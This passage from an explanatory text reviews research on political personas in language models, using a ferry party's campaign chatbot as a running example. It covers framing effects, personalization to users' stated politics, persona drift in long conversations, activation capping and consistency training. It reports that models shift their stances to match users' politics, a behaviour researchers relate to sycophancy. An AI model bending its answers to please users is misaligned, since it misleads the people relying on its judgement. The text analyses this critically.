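The staff could test this further using Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. They could find a direction for public versus private ownership in the stock model and measure it while the fine-tuned chatbot drafts its winter travel plan, with no mention of the party or politics. They could then remove that direction from the chatbot's activations and have the chatbot draft the plan again. If the new plan still keeps the boats public and loses only phrases such as "our water", the direction encoded the party's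 way of talking. If the new plan puts the route out to tender, the chatbot had been using the position to decide what to recommend.

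## How the wording of a prompt shifts a political persona

Even if fine-tuning has given the ferry party's chatbot a firm position, its answers also depend on the prompt, and voters write part of that. They rarely use the neutral paraphrases that testers prefer, and some want the chatbot to contradict its party.

### Five influences on one answer

Suppose a voter asks, "Now that the ferries are bleeding the island dry, shouldn't the council finally bring in a professional operator?" The question assumes heavy losses, uses the flattering term "professional operator" for a private company and doesn't mention a sale. A model that accepts this framing may begin "Yes, a professional operator could…" and still finish with "Our water, our boats", a slogan against selling the ferries.

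At least five things influence the reply:

- the weights, including whatever fine-tuning taught
- the staff's system prompt
- the wording of the question
- anything voters say about themselves, such as which party they belong to
- any argument against the party's position

One way to picture how they combine is to add them up as log-odds:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = weights + system prompt + wording + identity + argument

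Here p is the probability that the model opposes the sale. Suppose, with invented values, that the weights contribute 1.5 and the system prompt 1.0, so the total is 2.5 and p is 92%. If the loaded question subtracts 1.5, p falls to 73%. If the voter also claims to belong to a party that favours the sale, and this subtracts another 1.0, p falls to 50%. A counter-argument might then subtract 1.0 more, lowering p to 27%, or it might strengthen the model's opposition and add 1.0, raising p to 73%.

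Real models may not add influences this neatly, but the sum illustrates how the same question can affect two models differently. Subtracting 1.5 from a total of 4.0 lowers p only from 98% to 92%, while subtracting it from 0.5 lowers p from 62% to 27%. Training that raises a model's total could therefore protect it even if loaded questions lower that total as much as any other model's.

The experiments below all measure how prompts affect stock models, not models fine-tuned on one party's text. It remains unknown whether such fine-tuning would make a persona less sensitive to a prompt's wording.

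### Contested terms and loaded premises

*Framing the Narrative* introduces POLI-SHIFT, a dataset for measuring how far a model's stance moves towards the politics implied by a prompt. The researchers tested ten stock models, seven with open weights and three closed. The questions covered ten topics, including immigration, gun control and the war in Ukraine, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers scored the stance of each answer on a five-point scale.

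To test contested terms, the researchers wrote each question in two versions. One asks whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion". The other refers to "the Kiev regime" and a "special military operation". Both versions propose the same policy, but the models' answers differed by an average of 0.74 points in the direction the wording favoured.

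Loaded premises produced a larger average gap, 1.14 points, but this number is harder to interpret because the opposing multiple-choice items made separate claims, for example that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and that immigration lowers wages. A model can agree with both without changing its position on immigration. Among the open-weight models, this happened in about a fifth of the combinations of model, topic and country, and these combinations accounted for 38% of the gap.

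In the free-text version, the question contained the premise, as in "How does immigration depress wages…?", so a model that simply answered it could seem to have changed sides. The 0.74 for contested terms is closer to a pure effect of wording, although "unprovoked" and "regime" also make claims.

Averaging the paper's results for individual models shows how much the format mattered:

| Gap between opposing prompts | Multiple choice | Free text |
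|---|---|---|
| Contested terms | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Loaded premises | 0.73 | 1.55 |

The free-text column is more relevant to a campaign chatbot. A model writing freely can replace the user's terms with its own, which may be why terms had less effect there. It can also reject a premise, but the models often built their answers around it.

A shift of half a point may leave a model on the same side of the neutral midpoint, so the researchers counted how often a change of terms moved an answer across it. This happened in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. The closed models differed widely. With multiple-choice answers, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in no more than 0.9%.

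A model's resistance to one kind of prompt also did not predict its resistance to the other. In the multiple-choice format, Qwen 3.6 27B responded least of any open-weight model to contested terms (0.51) and most to loaded premises (1.26). Command A responded strongly to terms (1.19) and least to premises (0.37). The ferry party's staff would therefore have to test both "professional operator" and "bleeding the island dry".

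### What users say about themselves

POLI-SHIFT also tests whether a model adjusts to the user. The researchers placed a short biography of the user before an unchanged survey question. One biography describes a liberal Black man in his 40s who completed secondary education, and another describes the same man as conservative. Across eight models, the average difference between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

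After adjusting for the other characteristics, ideology explained between 10% and 37% of the remaining variation in each model's answers. No other attribute, including race, gender, age and education, explained more than 2%. The analysis left out Gemini, which gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts with biographies and failed to answer more often for conservative users than for liberal ones.

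A model could treat a user's politics as a preference to satisfy or as a role to play. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *GermanPartiesQA*. They gave six commercial models 418 statements from the Wahl-o-Mat, a German voting advice application, then repeated the test with descriptions of leading politicians added to the prompts. "I am" prompts presented the user as the politician, while "You are" prompts told the model to be the politician. The researchers expected "You are" to replace the model's usual positions and "I am" to shift them only partly.

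The detailed results are for ChatGPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. An answer scored 1 if it matched the party's, 0.5 if exactly one of the two was neutral, and 0 if they were opposed. The table shows agreement with the politician's own party as a percentage.

| Politician's party | No persona | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| CDU-CSU (conservative) | 54.7 | 63.4 | 67.8 |
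| Greens | 63.5 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| FDP (economic liberal) | 53.3 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3 | 54.6 | 55.9 |
| Left | 58.8 | 69.2 | 65.4 |

Agreement rose by an average of 8.9 points with "I am" prompts and 8.6 with "You are" prompts. Batzner and colleagues report no notable difference between the two forms. Some gaps between them, such as the 4.4 points for the CDU-CSU, are larger than the variation between repeated runs, but neither form consistently had the stronger effect. The researchers prefer the word "personalization" to "sycophancy" because a benchmark cannot show that a model intends to flatter.

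The similarity, whatever we call it, is a problem for the ferry party because a voter who says he is a councillor for a rival party might shift the chatbot about as much as an instruction to play that councillor would.

Both forms were also poor at reproducing a particular party's positions. For three of the six politicians, ChatGPT-3.5's answers matched another party more often than the politician's own. When it played the AfD's Alice Weidel, its answers matched her party's about 56% of the time, compared with about 64% for both the CDU-CSU and the FDP. Its answers had moved to the right without reproducing the AfD's programme. The fine-tuned models of Paschalides and colleagues similarly often failed to separate neighbouring positions.

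### How far a written persona moves a model

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tested longer and more forceful descriptions. They wrote twelve personas of 70 to 250 words, covering economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian positions at three levels of intensity each. They put each persona in the system prompt of seven stock models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered 70 questions ten times with each persona and ten times with none, giving 63,700 responses.

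The persona explained 88% of the variance in scores on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, which runs from progress to tradition. The choice of model explained less than 3% on either axis, and differences in how models responded to particular personas explained another 5% to 8%. DeepSeek moved 3.9 points with a long but politically neutral persona and 37.8 points with the most extreme partisan ones, so the length of the persona alone did not cause the shift, at least for DeepSeek.

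The share of variance that personas explain depends heavily on which personas the researchers chose. Suppose two models start 10 points apart, and one persona moves both models 40 points in one direction while another moves them 40 points in the other. Each model starts 5 points from their average, so the variance is 5² = 25 between models and 40² = 1,600 between personas, and the personas explain 98% of the total. If milder personas moved the models only 5 points each way, they would explain 50%.

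Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the large share of variance explained by personas, 88–93%, is partly due to their design, since they wrote the personas to cover the political range. They also cite an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues that held the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording, and found that differences between models explained more than 90% of the variance. The 88–93% figure is good evidence that a strong system prompt can override a stock model's usual position, but it does not mean that prompts matter nine times as much as training.

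More forceful instructions did not always produce more extreme answers. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers on economics with the most radical version of the left-wing persona than with the middle version. The researchers suggest that safety training may have limited the shift, or that stronger wording had diminishing returns, but their data cannot separate these explanations. A more strident system prompt therefore might not make the ferry party's chatbot take a firmer line.

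The models also had trouble producing unusual combinations of positions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked for economic and social positions together. All seven models came 6 to 13 points closer to the left-progressive and right-traditional corners of the chart than to the other two. If the ferry party wanted both public boats and a ban on Sunday sailings, a prompt might not be enough to make a model support both. But the questionnaire may contribute to this pattern, because some of its questions affect more than one axis.

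### Whether models move more easily to the right

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* used 200,000 short descriptions of synthetic personas, such as historians and business owners. The researchers added either "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each description and had seven off-the-shelf models take the Political Compass Test. On average, the right-authoritarian label moved Llama 3.1 70B 4.67 points right and 7.18 points towards authority, while the left-libertarian label moved it only 1.02 points left and 1.90 points towards liberty. Larger models generally moved further than smaller ones.

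The same group had already found a similar asymmetry in four small models (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024, *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models using Synthetic Personas*). All four moved right and towards authority when given the right-authoritarian label, while the results for the left-libertarian label were mixed. Given the left-libertarian label, Mistral 7B moved 2.18 points left in the earlier experiment but 0.68 points right in the later one. Results for small models seem to depend on details of the set-up, which makes the larger models' results more persuasive.

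One explanation for the asymmetry is that stock models usually start on the left-libertarian side and have further to move in the other direction. The economic results from Bućan and colleagues support this. Their most extreme right-wing persona moved models an average of 52 points on the chart, compared with 38 for the left-wing one. Even so, the left-wing persona brought models within 7.9 points of the left end of the economic axis, while the right-wing persona left them 11.5 points from the right end.

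The starting point explains the results less well for authority and liberty. On that axis, which runs from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty), the models started at about 56. The hardline authoritarian persona moved them down 50 points, or 89% of the way to 0, while the radical libertarian persona moved them up 29 points, or about 67% of the way to 100. Bućan and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to where the models started, but here the authoritarian persona had a stronger effect even after adjusting for that. Its description may also have matched the questions more closely.

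The asymmetry in POLI-SHIFT was the opposite. Compared with questions from national election surveys, wording from the side that liberal users' biographies favoured moved answers by 0.74 points, and opposing wording moved them by 0.23. So not every kind of prompt moves models more easily to the right.

A model fine-tuned to oppose privatising a ferry might start near one end of the scale. Prompts that favour the sale could then move it further than prompts that oppose it, because it has more room to move in that direction. The staff would need to report where its answers ended up as well as how far they moved.

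### Why opposing arguments can harden a persona

The results so far suggest that models adapt to the politics in a prompt, but Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, found the opposite in debates. He gave four small stock models eight political personas, from far left to far right. The models replied to 180 posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. In one condition, the model answered the original post, and in the other, it answered the comment that the post's author had judged the best challenge to it.

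When the models had to answer these comments, they adhered more strongly to their assigned ideologies and produced extreme content more often. A judge model scored adherence using

score = 0.6 × match with the ideology + 0.3 × rhetorical intensity + 0.1 × presence of typical themes

The first two parts run from 1 to 5 and the third is 0 or 1, so the maximum is 4.6. If a reply's ideological match stayed at 4 while its intensity rose from 2 to 5, its score would rise by 0.9. The score can therefore rise because the language is angrier, without any change in policy.

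Other features of the experiment limit what it shows about resistance to argument. The comments challenged the post, so a persona that already disagreed with the post might have agreed with the comment. Some of the personas' instructions were to disagree or be sceptical, which could have encouraged combative replies. The judge was a version of one of the four models that wrote the replies, and no humans checked its scores.

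The two reactions are compatible because the model has a different task in each. In POLI-SHIFT, a stock assistant with no partisan persona helps a user whose politics are visible. Preference training can reward agreement with users, which *Framing the Narrative* suggests as a possible cause of such adaptation. In Olejnik's debates, the model speaks as a partisan replying to someone else's argument. The pretraining data contains many online arguments in which partisans respond by attacking the other side, so an attack may be the most probable continuation.

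The same argument could then have opposite effects depending on who makes it. If a voter writes, "I've supported the party all my life, but the losses worry me," the ferry chatbot could concede that a private partner deserves consideration. If the voter instead quotes a ferry company's director making the same point about losses, the chatbot might denounce profiteers and reject any partnership. None of these experiments changed the speaker while keeping the argument fixed, so this explanation still needs a test.

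A model could also concede on policy while using stronger rhetoric in the same answer. It might denounce private operators more angrily than before, repeat "Our water, our boats" twice and then accept a 30-year lease as a compromise. A score that mixes stance with intensity could record this as greater loyalty to the party.

### Political Consistency Training

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) train models to resist one kind of political inconsistency. They compare how a model handles matching requests about subjects from opposite sides of politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. In their main example, GPT-5.5 writes a long critique of Christianity but declines to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering more limited criticism instead. A reader who saw only one answer could easily miss the difference.

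Political Consistency Training (PCT) tries to improve two measures at once. Sentiment Consistency compares the framing and rhetoric of paired answers, and a model can do well on it by being equally evasive about everything. Helpfulness Consistency scores whether the answers are direct and substantive, and a model can do well on it by readily arguing whatever each prompt suggests.

PCT uses reinforcement learning, with judge models scoring the answers. For some prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness. For the others, it is

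reward = score for balance × score for helpfulness

To judge balance, Phan and colleagues generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. The judge rates the model's answer from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the reward is highest at 3. Because the balance and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a useless answer gets no reward even if it is perfectly balanced, and a helpful answer gets more as its framing becomes more balanced.

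The model is Qwen3-14B, trained with LoRA on roughly 1,000 prompts. The first two rows below use the paper's own measures, and the third uses a separate benchmark of paired political requests.

| | Before PCT | After PCT | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% |
| Even-handedness | 82% | 98% | 91% |

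These are large improvements, and the model that judged the paper's own measures was not the one used in training. But Helpfulness Consistency averages the helpfulness of individual answers, so a model that helped one side fully and the other not at all would score 50%, the same as one that half-helped both. The separate even-handedness benchmark is better evidence of equal treatment because it compares each pair of answers. The balance score also depends on the generated left- and right-leaning answers, so if one was more extreme than the other, the midpoint would be biased.

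Instructions alone were less successful. When the researchers used a public system prompt to tell Claude models to be even-handed, Sentiment Consistency rose but Helpfulness Consistency fell by about as much.

A model trained with PCT should write a leaflet in favour of selling the ferries and another against with equal skill and conviction, if asked for both. A chatbot loyal to a party that opposes the sale should write only the second and explain why it will not write the first. The more loyal it was, the worse it would do on PCT's measures. Using PCT on a fine-tuned partisan model could therefore remove the position the party wanted it to keep.

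The ferry party's staff could adapt the method by replacing the score for balance with a score for agreement with the party's policy. They would also add hostile terms, loaded premises and voters from rival parties to the prompts. They would still need the helpfulness score, because the model could otherwise get full marks for agreement by repeating "No sale" to every question. Phan and colleagues suggest a similar approach to sycophancy, with sycophantic and contrarian answers at the two ends of the scale, but they have not tested it.

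### What a test on fine-tuned models would need

To find out whether training on a party's speeches makes a position more resistant, researchers would have to compare several versions of the same model:

- the stock model
- the stock model with a prompt describing the party
- a copy fine-tuned on the party's speeches
- the fine-tuned copy with the same prompt
- a copy fine-tuned on a similar amount of neutral text

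Each version would answer the same policy questions, worded in neutral, party-friendly and hostile ways. Unlike POLI-SHIFT's premise items, every loaded wording would have to end with the same question, such as "Should the council sell the ferries?". The judge could then score the answer to that question separately from whether the model accepted the premise.

Users would describe themselves as party supporters, as opponents, or not at all. Each prompt would contain no argument against the party's position, an argument in the user's own voice, or the same argument quoted from someone else. With ten propositions and five repetitions, this design needs 5 × 10 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 6,750 answers, about a tenth as many as Bućan and colleagues collected.

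The main measure could be the framing gap:

gap = average stance with friendly wording − average stance with hostile wording

Suppose the gap is 1.2 points for the stock model with the party prompt and 0.5 for the fine-tuned copy with the same prompt. The difference of 0.7 would suggest that fine-tuning reduces the gap. A sixth combination, the copy trained on neutral text with the same prompt, is also worth adding. If its gap is also 0.5, the party's speeches are not the cause of the reduction.

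A small gap can also be misleading. If the fine-tuned model already gives the most extreme answer to every question, friendly wording cannot move it further. The propositions should therefore include some on which the party holds a qualified position, such as allowing private freight boats but not private passenger services. The judge should also score intensity separately from stance.

The chatbot should again be compared with the party members it imitates. A good spokesman who hears that the ferries are "bleeding the island dry" may dispute the figure, admit that the losses are real and still oppose a sale. If the chatbot can keep its position only by ignoring the losses, it is less persuasive than those members, even if its stance never changes.

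## How a persona changes over a long conversation

Loaded wording or a voter's stated politics can change a single answer from the ferry party's chatbot. In a long conversation, the earlier exchanges also influence each reply, because the model processes them again before writing it. After thirty messages about the ferries' losses, the voter's complaints and the chatbot's own concessions take up far more of the text than the staff's instructions. Most research on persona drift has used stock models that either follow a prompt or act as ordinary assistants. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, instead tested models they had fine-tuned on the words of judges, school board members and councillors.

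### Measuring drift without disturbing the conversation

To measure drift, a tester asks the same probe questions at the start of a conversation and at intervals afterward, then compares the answers. The tester has to keep the probes and their answers out of the conversation, because the model continues from whatever text is in it. If the ferry chatbot opposes a sale in answer to a probe and that answer stays in the conversation, the chatbot may keep opposing the sale for longer than it otherwise would.

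Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, avoid this by copying the conversation at a chosen point, putting the probe to the copy and then discarding the copy. They also separate the effect of a conversation's content from that of its length. Each real conversation has a control with the same length and turn structure but filled with meaningless text, and they calculate

drift gap = average score after the filler − average score after the real conversation

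where a higher score means that the answer fits the expected persona better. The ferry party's staff could put twenty probes to copies made after thirty exchanges. If the chatbot opposed a sale in 19 answers after filler and in only 12 after a voter's complaints, the length of the conversation could not explain the difference.

The tester also has to decide how to compare the answers. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, convert each answer into an embedding and calculate

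drift = 1 − cosine similarity between the first answer and the later one

Comparing embeddings works for detecting a change of subject or manner, but it can miss a reversal of stance. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for how much an answer discusses ferries, how much it discusses fares, and which side it takes (positive for opposing a sale). The chatbot's first answer opposes the sale because fares would rise, and its embedding is (3, 3, 1).

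| Later answer | Embedding | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the sale because fares would fall | (3, 3, −1) | 0.11 |
| Opposes the sale because the boats are a public service | (3, 0, 1) | 0.27 |

The reversal gets less than half the drift score of a new argument for the same policy. Real embeddings are less clear-cut, but ParliaBench's party alignment score has the same weakness. The staff therefore also need to label each answer's stance. They should also ask each probe several times at the start to see how much the answers vary by chance.

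Probes can also make a persona look more stable than it is. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models still answered direct questions in persona while the persona faded from their ordinary conversation. The ferry chatbot might still oppose a sale when asked, yet help the voter plan one in its other replies. A tester should therefore also label a sample of the ordinary replies.

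### Fading attention to the instructions

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, which shaped much of this research, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. They proposed that models pay less attention to their instructions as the conversation gets longer.

A model uses attention to weigh earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, and the weights add up to 1. If the ferry chatbot's instructions take up 200 tokens and the conversation 800, an even spread would give the instructions 20% of the attention. Once the conversation reaches 9,800 tokens, the instructions' share would fall to 2%. Real models spread attention unevenly, so the true share could be much larger or smaller. Leins and colleagues explain that split-softmax, Li and colleagues' remedy, guarantees the instructions a minimum share.

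The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because its models are several generations old. Its explanation also fits role-play prompting better than fine-tuning, because a persona stored in a model's weights has no fixed block of text whose share of attention can shrink. The recent conversation can still move the model away from that persona, however. More recent experiments suggest that the topic of a conversation can affect the persona more than its length does.

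### Drift away from the default assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift inside three stock instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost, and to answer 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. A judge model removed the answers that did not play the role. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role and for the model's ordinary assistant manner, and calculated

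Assistant Axis = average for the default assistant − average across the roles

The method resembles the one for persona vectors, but it compares the assistant with many characters instead of a single trait. A reply's position on the axis shows how closely its activations resemble the assistant's.

The researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four domains. The tested models stayed within their usual range when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with each of the three models that played the user.

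The content of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a reply's position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. If political chatbots behave similarly, one message from a voter who lost her job when the winter sailings stopped could shift the persona more than another voter's twenty questions about timetables.

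To limit drift, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes the activations at chosen layers according to

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the layer's activations, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. For a reply at 3, the bracket equals −2, so the formula moves the reply up to 5. A reply at 7 stays where it is. The researchers set τ near the assistant's average position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

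Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The 60% figure comes from 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a harmful persona, so it mainly measures resistance to such instructions. The evidence for long conversations consists of case studies.

Such a cap could weaken a partisan persona. In Gemma and Llama, "zealot" was among the roles least like the assistant, while the traits closest to the assistant included "moderate" in Gemma and "diplomatic" in Llama. When the researchers pushed a model playing an eco-extremist towards the assistant, it recommended boycotts and reports to regulators instead of vandalism. That is safer, but the same push might make the ferry chatbot give a balanced review of the council's options instead of opposing a sale.

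The axis also measures only how far a persona is from the assistant, so it gives little information about what the persona stands for. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A chatbot might likewise switch from a ferry campaigner to a privatiser with little change in its position on the axis.

The staff could apply the method to the party's persona by finding a direction that separates the fine-tuned chatbot's activations in fresh conversations from the stock model's. Capping activations along that direction would keep the chatbot near the party's persona instead of the assistant's. The staff would still have to check the chatbot's stances, because the direction might mostly represent the party's slogans.

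### Fine-tuned judges, board members and councillors

Merrill and Srivastava provide more direct evidence about fine-tuning. They converted public Zoom recordings into transcripts that name each speaker, which gave them about 1.72 million words from three institutions:

| Institution | Transcripts | Words |
|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia Court of Appeals | 10 | 193,712 |
| Albemarle County School Board, Virginia | 32 | 594,253 |
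| Waipā District Council, New Zealand | 80 | 933,272 |

The study used QLoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-OSS 120B to produce a given speaker's next turn. One version of the data also labelled what each turn did, such as proposing a motion or asking for clarification. Both the fine-tuned models and the comparison models, which had no fine-tuning, received a prompt with a description of the speaker, sample remarks and figures such as how often the speaker asks questions. The results therefore show what fine-tuning adds to a detailed role-play prompt.

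The models then simulated whole meetings, taking turns to speak until a simulated clock ran out. The school board's agenda, for example, included votes on mask rules and on the use of AI in classrooms. To measure drift, Merrill and Srivastava trained a classifier on the real speakers' remarks and used it to predict the speaker of each simulated turn. They compared its accuracy in the first and last tenths of each meeting. If the classifier correctly identified the speaker in 30% of the early turns and 20% of the late ones, the drift would be −0.10.

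Fine-tuning reduced the average size of this drift from 0.128 to 0.080, and the fine-tuned version was more stable in 12 of 18 comparisons (three models, three institutions, with and without the action labels). This is only weak evidence that fine-tuning makes a persona last longer, because 18 coin tosses would give at least 12 heads about 12% of the time.

The average also depends heavily on the appeals court, which has the smallest dataset. Drift there was −0.448 and −0.383 for the two prompted versions of GPT-OSS, and −0.302 and −0.353 for those of Qwen. Fine-tuning reduced the magnitude of all four to 0.16 or less. Without these four comparisons, the average drift would be about 0.06 for the prompted models and 0.07 for the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning seems to have prevented a few large shifts without making the typical persona steadier.

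Many of the fine-tuned speakers became easier to recognise as the meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava suggest this is because the training examples showed a speaker replying to earlier dialogue, and there is little to reply to at the start of a simulated meeting. (One figure's caption defines the change in the opposite direction from the text, but this does not affect its size.) The ferry party's staff plan to train on single questions paired with passages from speeches. If this explanation is right, that training would resemble the start of a conversation more than its later parts, so it would be better to include some long conversations too.

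These meetings were also a weak test of fading attention. Each model received only the most recent 1,024 tokens of the discussion, so the amount of earlier text stopped growing after the first few minutes. A campaign chatbot that receives the whole conversation might drift differently.

A speaker can be recognisable without holding a stable position. The classifier learned from the speakers' style, so it could identify a board member even if she had just abandoned her policy. Merrill and Srivastava tested positions separately by asking GPT-5 whether each speaker's comments were consistent with their later vote. Each cell below gives the score for prompting alone, then for prompting plus fine-tuning.

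| Model | Action labels | Turns attributed to the right speaker | Comments consistent with vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | No | 0.16 → 0.23 | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.89 → 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.65 → 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 0.18 → 0.30 | 0.93 → 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | No | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Yes | 0.15 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.59 |

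Fine-tuning made the speakers more recognisable in all six rows but made their votes less consistent with their comments in four. The vote figures are uncertain. The prompted models attempted a vote only 9–17% of the time when one was called for, compared with 30–55% for the fine-tuned models, so the prompted models' scores probably come from fewer votes. GPT-5 also agreed with the majority of human judges only 71% of the time on whether votes were consistent with comments.

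Like the agreement score for reworded questions, this score does not measure whether a model took the right side. To check that, the ferry party would also have to compare the chatbot's early and late stances with the party's programme.

Crowd workers shown a real excerpt beside a simulated one picked the real one 45.5% of the time. Each excerpt contained only four turns, which is enough to judge whether people sound natural but far too few to notice that somebody has changed sides.

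Fine-tuning made the personas less dependent on the prompt. In a separate test, classifiers judged whether a turn could have come from the intended speaker. With the action labels, removing the whole prompt cut the share of turns that passed from 32% to 9% in the prompted models and from 64% to 34% in the fine-tuned ones, so the fine-tuned models kept about half their pass rate. Removing only the numerical profile of the speaker's habits raised the fine-tuned models' pass rate to 89%, so a long description can interfere with what a model has already learned.

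### How much drift differs between models

Many developers will build political chatbots on whichever stock model is available, and these models vary widely. Ding and colleagues compared 23 of them, from ten organisations, using snapshots of one real coding session with 1,242 user turns. They mainly used five questions about the assistant's relationship to coding, such as what its favourite programming language was. A reply that disclaimed any preference scored up to 3, and one that enthusiastically chose Python could score 0.

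For the 22 models tested at all 12 points in the session, the average drift gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. The largest gap was more than a quarter of the scale. Of all 23 models, 17 had gaps of at least 0.30. Neither the developer nor the use of extended reasoning predicted the size of the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest, for example, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed almost no drift. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted most (a gap of 1.20), GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between.

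Across a larger set of 57 coding sessions, drift was already present at the first measurement and then declined slightly, rather than growing steadily. Text from unrelated sessions produced a similar shift, so the history of one particular session was not the cause. Coding programs often replace old messages with a summary to save space, but this did not restore the assistant's manner. The average change in the drift gap over 169 summaries was only −0.03.

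The drift scores depend on which model does the scoring. Average drift in the larger set was positive under some of the five judge models and negative under others, although their scores were more consistent about which models drifted most. The main comparison also gave every model a transcript that Claude had written, so the other models may have picked up some of Claude's manner from it.

These results concern an assistant's manner in coding sessions, where a stock model that starts naming its favourite language has become less neutral. The ferry party would mostly worry about the opposite drift, from partisan to neutral. The party's staff can't assume that a chatbot will stay equally stable after they move it to a newer base model, even one from the same developer. They would have to repeat both the fine-tuning and the drift tests.

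### Where unguided conversations end up

Drift can also lead toward a particular state. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) prompted models to debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model supporting a proposition and the other opposing it. Some debates were between two copies of the same model, and others were between different models.

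Ko and Geiping embedded each reply and subtracted the average for its topic, so that debates would not look different merely because their topics differed. The conversations began close together but separated over time. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last replies settled into a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, after the term for states that a physical system tends to move towards.

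The pattern remained when two neutral discussants replaced the supporter and opponent, so the assigned sides did not create it. When two different models talked, they moved towards each other unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5's partners shifted towards its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily towards its partners. The point in embedding space where a model ends up mostly reflects how it talks, for the same reason that cosine similarity can miss a change of stance.

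Ko and Geiping cite a more extreme example from a 2025 Anthropic report. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with almost no words. Ko and Geiping also cite Taubenfeld and colleagues, who found that agents in simulated debates tended to fall back on the underlying model's social biases, whichever perspective they were supposed to represent. A persona that drifts may therefore end up with a political lean instead of returning to neutrality.

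If two rival parties built their chatbots on the same base model and had them argue in public, both chatbots might gradually take on that model's habits. Fine-tuning could also create a new attractor, such as an endless exchange of slogans. The ferry party's staff could look for one by having two copies of their chatbot talk to each other for 20 turns without further instructions, then repeating the test with different opening topics. The results would show where the chatbot tends to go without guidance, but they would not predict any particular conversation with a voter, who keeps introducing new subjects.

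### Reminders, relabelled histories and further training

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instructions. Leins and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations in which four stock models played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who was telling a friend about school. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them from the student. After every four turns, four judge models rated the strength of 18 symptoms, giving a total between 0 and 54.

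The researchers compared a short reminder to stay in character with a repeat of the full persona description. They sent each either three times on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting level. In another condition, a separate model read the latest exchanges and ratings and wrote a correction for the symptoms that had changed. Every message applied only to the student's next reply.

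| Intervention | Average score, first → last rating | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 → 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 → 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 → 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 → 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 → 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 → 18.9 | 87% |

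Sending reminders only after the persona drifted had no clear overall advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. It did not reduce the number of reminders either, since the median conversation needed four repeats of the full description or five short reminders. The effect of each reminder also wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score hardly changed over intervals with a reminder but fell by about five points over intervals without one, though the intervals without one include the steep decline at the start.

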